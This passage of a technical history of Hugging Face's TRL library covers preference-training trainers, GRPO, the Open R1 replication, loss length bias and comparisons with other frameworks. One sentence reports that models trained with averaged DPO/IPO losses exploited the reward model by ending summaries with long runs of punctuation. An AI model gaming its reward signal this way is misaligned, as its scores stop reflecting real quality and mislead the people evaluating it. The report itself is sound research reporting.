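Grinsztajn and colleagues then tested both versions of IPO and DPO by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to summarize Reddit posts. They scored the summaries with a reward model that matched human rankings about 72% of the time on new data. For IPO, the best β was 0.01 with summing and 0.3 with averaging. These settings are closer than the β values suggest, because the first sets a target gap of 50 in total and the second sets one of 1.67 per token, or 75 in total for two summaries of 45 tokens each.

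Averaging gave higher rewards at a given length, for both DPO and IPO, but the final rewards were similar with and without it. The averaged versions were also more likely to exploit the reward model late in training by ending summaries with long runs of punctuation. These results support averaging as a way to control length, but not as a clear improvement in quality. Hugging Face now also offers a length-normalized DPO loss, called "sigmoid_norm", and credits the idea to SimPO, another preference method.

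DPOTrainer now has 15 named losses, and users can combine several of them with different weights. IPO is still on the list, but the pair version of KTO isn't.

### Separate trainers for KTO, ORPO and CPO

The pair version of KTO became unnecessary once the method had its own trainer, KTOTrainer, which accepts single labeled responses. If users give it pairs, it splits them and labels the chosen responses desirable and the rejected ones undesirable. Hugging Face credits the original work to Pablo Vicente and three Zephyr coauthors: Rasul, Younes Belkada and Lewis Tunstall.

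Ethayarajh, an outside researcher and KTO's lead inventor, also worked on the trainer. In TRL 0.8.2, described in Hugging Face's release notes *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*, Ethayarajh and another contributor, claralp, fixed bugs that made KTO training hang or report wrong information. In the same release, Tunstall, an H4 member, made the method easier to use by speeding up the data processing and giving the example script a better model, dataset and chat format.

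Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), from the South Korean university KAIST, combines SFT and preference training in one stage and has no reference model. Its loss has two parts:

loss = −log p_c − λ · log σ(log(odds_c / odds_r))

p_c is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigns to the chosen answer's tokens, and each answer's odds are p / (1 − p). The first term of the loss is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer. The second, weighted by λ, raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

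If p is 0.5 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one, the odds are 1 and 0.25, and their ratio is 4. The second part of the loss is then 0.22 before weighting. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is 0.69 + 0.02 = 0.71, so nearly all of it comes from SFT.

H4 had gotten poor results when it applied DPO to Mistral 7B without a separate SFT stage. ORPO's inventors also started from Mistral, and trained one of their models on UltraFeedback. *Reference-free Monolitic Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO)*, a blog post by one of the inventors, jiwooya1000, reports that their 7-billion-parameter models matched or beat Zephyr-7B and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval. These are the inventors' own results, but they suggest that the SFT part of the loss can replace a separate SFT stage.

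H4 quickly adopted ORPO. In April 2024, H4, Argilla and KAIST used it to train Zephyr 141B, a model about 20 times the size of Zephyr-7B.

The third separate trainer was for Contrastive Preference Optimization (CPO), which also works without a reference model. A first-time contributor with the username fe1ixxu wrote CPOTrainer, and Hugging Face released it with ORPOTrainer.

| Method | Training data | Reference model | Form in TRL |
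|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | yes | DPOTrainer |
| IPO | pairs | yes | option in DPOTrainer |
| KTO | single labeled responses | yes | first an option in DPOTrainer, then KTOTrainer |
| ORPO | pairs | no | ORPOTrainer |
| CPO | pairs | no | CPOTrainer |

### From experimental to stable

Each new trainer adds code that someone has to maintain as TRL and its dependencies change. TRL had no separate place for less established methods until contributor August-murr added an experimental section in version 0.24.0. According to Hugging Face's *Releases* page, contributors moved the KTO, ORPO and CPO trainers there in version 0.26.0, along with PPOTrainer and several others.

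IPO remained in the stable part of TRL because it was only an option in DPOTrainer, which stayed there. ORPO's trainer did not, even though H4 had used ORPO for a major model and included it in the handbook.

The same release moved TRL's Judges, an attempt at a common interface for different ways of evaluating a model's output. In its version 1.0 announcement, Hugging Face said this interface "was never really used". It didn't match how people evaluated models, and it added a layer between users and the underlying code. The maintainers concluded that they should have released the individual evaluation tools without it.

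TRL's maintainers now apply that lesson to trainers. DPOTrainer and KTOTrainer have a lot in common, but the maintainers prefer to duplicate the code and keep the copies as similar as possible, where many programmers would use a shared base class. They reason that preference methods change too fast for anyone to know which parts will stay common, and that a wrong guess would affect every trainer built on it.

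The maintainers decide which methods become stable by weighing usage against the work of maintaining them, so a method can qualify because many people use it or because the maintainers have made it easy enough to support. The announcement gives no numerical threshold, which leaves a good deal to their judgment.

KTO is the clearest example of the rule. Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* page for version 1.0 called KTO's return to the stable part of TRL "a high-priority task" and said that its code first had to match the design of the core trainers. In March 2026, Hugging Face named KTO as one of the next candidates, along with newer trainers for distillation. Albert Villanova del Moral then refactored KTOTrainer.

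By version 1.11.0, KTOTrainer was back in the main library, and Hugging Face listed it beside the SFT, DPO and GRPO trainers. It had its own command, so users could run it without writing code. The refactoring suggests that easier maintenance mattered at least as much as demand. A general DistillationTrainer, which trains a model to match a teacher model's next-token probabilities, became stable in the same version. TRL has since reached version 1.12.0.

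## Open R1, GRPO and TRL as infrastructure for others

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. DeepSeek trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from its 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning. The company published R1's weights and a technical report, but not its training data or code. Hugging Face started Open R1 the same month to rebuild the missing parts in public, using TRL for training.

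### How GRPO works

PPO uses a value model to estimate how well a response should do. GRPO gets that estimate from the other responses to the same prompt, which saves the memory a value model would need. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* page explains how TRL does this. In outline:

1. The model writes a group of responses to one prompt.
2. A reward function scores each response. For a math problem it can simply check the final answer, so there is no need for a reward model.
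3. The trainer turns each score r into an advantage A, which measures how the response did relative to its group: A = (r − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The trainer updates the model so that tokens in responses with positive advantages become more likely and tokens in the others less likely.

If the model writes four answers to a math problem and the checker gives them rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. (The sample standard deviation, which divides by three instead of four, is 0.58 and gives ±0.87.) Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a wrong answer's good steps become less likely along with its bad ones. If all four answers are right, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem.

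For each token, the update multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the model wrote the answer. As in PPO, clipping limits the ratio's effect. With a limit of 0.2 and an advantage of +1, a ratio of 1.5 counts as 1.2, and the trainer stops raising that token's probability. By default, TRL makes only one update per batch of answers, so the ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect.

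GRPO's reported loss can be zero while the model is still learning, because the advantages in a group add up to zero. This has confused users. A user in the forum thread *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero* pointed out that the gradients, which determine the update, were not zero. The average reward is a better sign of progress than the loss.

### What Open R1 needed from TRL

The plan for Hugging Face's *Open R1* repository had three steps. The first was to replicate DeepSeek's distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate R1's output. The second was to replicate R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning and no SFT. The third was to train a base model into a full reasoning model in several stages.

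Judging by the commit history, Lewis Tunstall and Edward Beeching led the work. TechCrunch had identified the two as H4 in 2023. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, counted 190 commits by about May 2025. Tunstall made at least 63 and Beeching 30, together about half the total. Quentin Gallouédec, who wrote GRPOTrainer, came third with 14, and Kashif Rasul made five.

None of the seven training frameworks that Pan (2026) studied in *From RL Papers to Framework Code* had GRPO before DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, although GRPO was nearly a year old by then.

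Open R1 mainly needed fast generation from TRL. With DeepSeek's settings, the model generates 16 answers per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long, for a total of up to about 524,000 tokens. TRL can hand this work to vLLM, a program built to run language models quickly. On a single machine, vLLM can share the GPUs with the trainer. For larger jobs, Open R1 used one machine for vLLM and the rest for training. Hugging Face recommends the same layout in TRL's documentation for models above 70 billion parameters, with an example that uses four machines for training and a fifth for generation.

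Because generation runs in separate software, vLLM and the training code can assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The model then learns from answers that, strictly speaking, a different model wrote, which can destabilize training. TRL corrects for this by default. If the training code assigns an answer 1.5 times the probability that vLLM did, TRL can multiply that answer's update by 1.5, up to a cap. Pan found 48 reports of training failures in the frameworks' public forums, and users blamed this mismatch in 12 of them, more than any other cause.

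It is harder to say which changes went from Open R1 back into TRL. Gallouédec worked on both, so requests could easily pass between them. The two projects share a machine layout, but that doesn't show which had it first. The clearest evidence is in Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a collection of TRL settings for reproducing published methods. Its GRPO example for DeepSeek-R1 is explicitly based on an Open R1 recipe.

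The learning rate in that example, 0.00004, may be a mistake. It is the same as in Open R1's SFT recipe and 133 times the rate in the *Paper Index* example for INTELLECT-2, another reasoning model trained with a form of GRPO. Someone probably copied it from the SFT stage.

### What Open R1 achieved

Hugging Face completed the first step in May 2025 with Mixture-of-Thoughts, a dataset of 350,000 checked R1 solutions in math, coding and science, and OpenR1-Distill-7B, a model trained on it. The table compares the model with DeepSeek's own distilled model, which started from the same base.

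| Benchmark | OpenR1-Distill-7B | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (math) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

OpenR1-Distill-7B's three leads are too small to mean much. Elsewhere in the repository, Hugging Face reports a second set of scores for DeepSeek's model that differ from these by up to 1.9 points. The 4.5-point deficit on MATH-500 is more likely to be real. The model is a good replication with a weakness in math.

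OpenR1-Distill-7B was trained with SFT alone, so Open R1's main result didn't use GRPO or replicate R1's reinforcement learning. The repository has a working GRPO script and example recipes, but Hugging Face hasn't marked the second or third step of the project as complete.

The project's datasets may have been as useful as its models. In February 2025, Hugging Face released 220,000 R1-generated solutions to math problems, and in March it released about 100,000 solutions to 10,000 competitive programming problems. It reported that a 32-billion-parameter model trained on the programming data could beat R1 on problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics.

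### The length bias

R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reason. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued that part of the growth could come from a flaw in GRPO's formula. GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one.

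Suppose the four answers in the earlier example have 100, 100, 400 and 200 tokens. The table shows the weight on each token under three versions of the loss. The second version comes from DAPO, a set of changes to GRPO. The third comes from Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues' own fix, with the maximum answer length set here to 1,000 tokens.

| Answer | Original GRPO | DAPO | Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
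| Right, 100 tokens | +1/400 | +1/800 | +1/4,000 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1/400 | −1/800 | −1/4,000 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −1/1,600 | −1/800 | −1/4,000 |
| Right, 200 tokens | +1/800 | +1/800 | +1/4,000 |

In the original version, the long wrong answer gets a quarter of the short one's penalty per token, so training favors longer wrong answers. DAPO divides by the total number of tokens, which gives all tokens in a group equal weight but still gives less weight per token to a group of long answers. Dr. GRPO removes the bias by dividing by a constant. Its weights are smaller here, but a higher learning rate can make up for that.

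Liu and colleagues found this bias in TRL's PPO loss. They listed the PPO code of TRL, two other libraries and two projects that had tried to replicate R1-Zero, and all five divided the loss by the length of the answer. They did not list TRL's GRPO code. They suspected that the practice came from pretraining, where all chunks of text have the same length and the division does no harm.

They also objected to dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. If one answer in 16 is right, the standard deviation is 0.24, and dividing by it multiplies the advantages by about 4, compared with 2 when half the answers are right.

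TRL's developers acted on part of this criticism. They added Dr. GRPO's loss as an option and let users turn off the division by the standard deviation. According to Pan, they made DAPO's version of the loss the default in August 2025. Hugging Face cites Liu and colleagues in the current documentation to explain why it dropped the original averaging. By default, TRL also leaves out the KL penalty, so it doesn't need a reference model, but it still divides by the standard deviation.

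A researcher who runs GRPOTrainer today with the default settings isn't using the algorithm that DeepSeek published. Two papers, one from early 2025 and one from 2026, could both report training "with GRPO in TRL" without specifying the loss, even though they used different ones.

It is less clear how much the choice matters. When Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems with GRPO, its answers kept getting longer even after reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports the same bias toward longer answers and links it to training on wrong answers. But in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), Dr. GRPO did not clearly improve performance. These results are compatible, since Liu and colleagues claimed shorter answers at similar accuracy, not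 higher accuracy.

### SmolLM3 and H4 in 2026

The last major recipe in the Alignment Handbook seems to be for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model that Hugging Face released in July 2025. SmolLM3 can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Its post-training combined SFT with Anchored Preference Optimization, a method related to DPO that TRL offers as a loss in DPOTrainer. Hugging Face used this preference method rather than GRPO, even though SmolLM3 came after Open R1.

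It is unclear what H4 does as a team in 2026. Gallouédec's profile still listed the group in November. But Hugging Face didn't mention H4, the handbook or Open R1 when it announced TRL 1.0 in March, and the last push to Open R1 that Ecosyste.ms recorded was around mid-2025. H4 may now be more of a label than a team that publishes recipes, or its members may be working together on things they haven't published.

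### Other projects that depend on TRL

By March 2026, TRL had more than 75 post-training methods and 3 million downloads a month. The number of downloads isn't the number of users, because a company that reinstalls TRL for every automated test can generate thousands of downloads, and anyone who installs a tool that depends on TRL usually downloads TRL too. In Hugging Face's figures, TRL had about 30 times as many downloads as verl, a rival library that ByteDance maintains, but fewer stars on GitHub.

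The projects built on TRL are better evidence of its influence. Unsloth and Axolotl, two popular tools for fine-tuning models, use its trainers directly. Pan adds ms-swift, whose reinforcement learning trainers build on TRL, and ART, which trains through both Unsloth and TRL. A change to TRL can therefore affect people who have never used it directly.

For example, suppose TRL's developers renamed "num_generations", the setting for the number of answers per group. A tool that still passed the old name would fail as soon as its users installed the new version, even though its own code hadn't changed. A changed default is worse in one way, because training still runs but gives different results. According to Hugging Face, TRL's developers found that their research codebase had already become a library that others rely on, without their having decided to make it one.

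With version 1.0, TRL's developers explicitly promised stability, so tools that use the stable trainers should be able to move to any later 1.x version without changes. They had spread the necessary breaking changes over the earlier 0.x releases, so the step to 1.0 was small. Experimental trainers, which carry no such promise, have "experimental" in their import path, so users can spot them in their own code.

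GRPOTrainer and the RLOO trainer are the most extreme example of the maintainers' preference for duplicated code. They are almost identical line for line, so developers have to make many fixes twice. Hugging Face's best argument for the duplication is that any shared design built around PPO's reward model would have become obsolete twice, because DPO didn't need a reward model and GRPO often replaces it with a simple checking function.

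### How TRL compares with other libraries

Hugging Face published a comparison of TRL with eight alternatives when it released version 1.0. TRL does well in the comparison, but Hugging Face chose the categories and made the qualitative ratings itself. The comparison also lists LLaMA-Factory as an alternative, even though LLaMA-Factory uses TRL for PPO and several preference methods.

The weaknesses that Hugging Face concedes are more informative:

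- **Scale.** TRL has no native tensor parallelism, which splits the calculations inside each layer across several GPUs. It can still train large models by spreading their weights over many GPUs, but this is less suited to the largest ones. Hugging Face notes that verl's developers have tested it at 671 billion parameters, the size of R1.
- **Speed.** GRPOTrainer mainly works synchronously, so generation and training take turns. If generation takes 60 seconds and the update takes 30, each step takes 90 seconds. Running them at the same time could bring that close to 60, but the model would then learn from answers by a slightly older version of itself. Several rivals already do this, and in March TRL had only an early design.

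In an independent study from October 2026, Pan counted how many recent reinforcement learning methods each of seven frameworks had adopted. The table combines those counts with Hugging Face's figures for three of the frameworks.

| | TRL | verl | OpenRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup burden, as rated by Hugging Face | low | very high | high |
| Monthly downloads, March 2026 | 3.0 million | 101,600 | 3,600 |
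| GitHub stars, October 2026 | 19,551 | 23,926 | 10,097 |
| Recent methods adopted | 24 | 30 | 9 |
| Adopted before the other six frameworks | 16 | 21 | 3 |

TRL quickly adopts methods that its maintainers want. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, was in TRL three days after its paper appeared. But TRL's maintainers are also the most likely to say no to a proposal. They declined or redirected 10 of 18 proposals for methods that no framework had adopted, often because demand was low or the methods would be too much work to maintain. verl's maintainers left most such proposals open.

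Demand is hard to measure this way because users rarely ask for methods in public. The most requested method, dynamic sampling, discards groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. It drew eight requests across the seven frameworks in 21 months. TRL is the only one of the seven that doesn't support it.

Pan also read the technical reports of 13 open-weight models with at least 100 billion parameters. None mentioned TRL, while four mentioned another of the seven frameworks. Most of the other models were trained with in-house systems. The sample leaves out some large models, such as Qwen3, but the result fits TRL's limits on scale. TRL's influence is probably much greater among people who train small and medium-sized models.

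Some smaller groups also maintain their own code. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has open-instruct, which includes a method that none of the seven frameworks has. A likely reason is that a group with its own code can change a loss without persuading anyone else to support it. Liu and colleagues, for instance, developed Dr. GRPO in their own framework, Oat.

Since March 2026, TRL's developers have released twelve more minor versions but no version 2.0. They have added an experimental trainer for GMPO, a GRPO variant that is less sensitive to outlier tokens. Pan found that they had also removed three other experimental trainers, as their rules allow.

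The largest change may be in TRL's ownership. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face and already develops a competing library, NeMo RL. The NeMo RL documentation describes a training backend for models with more than 100 billion parameters, the range where TRL is weakest. If the deal closes, Nvidia will control both libraries.
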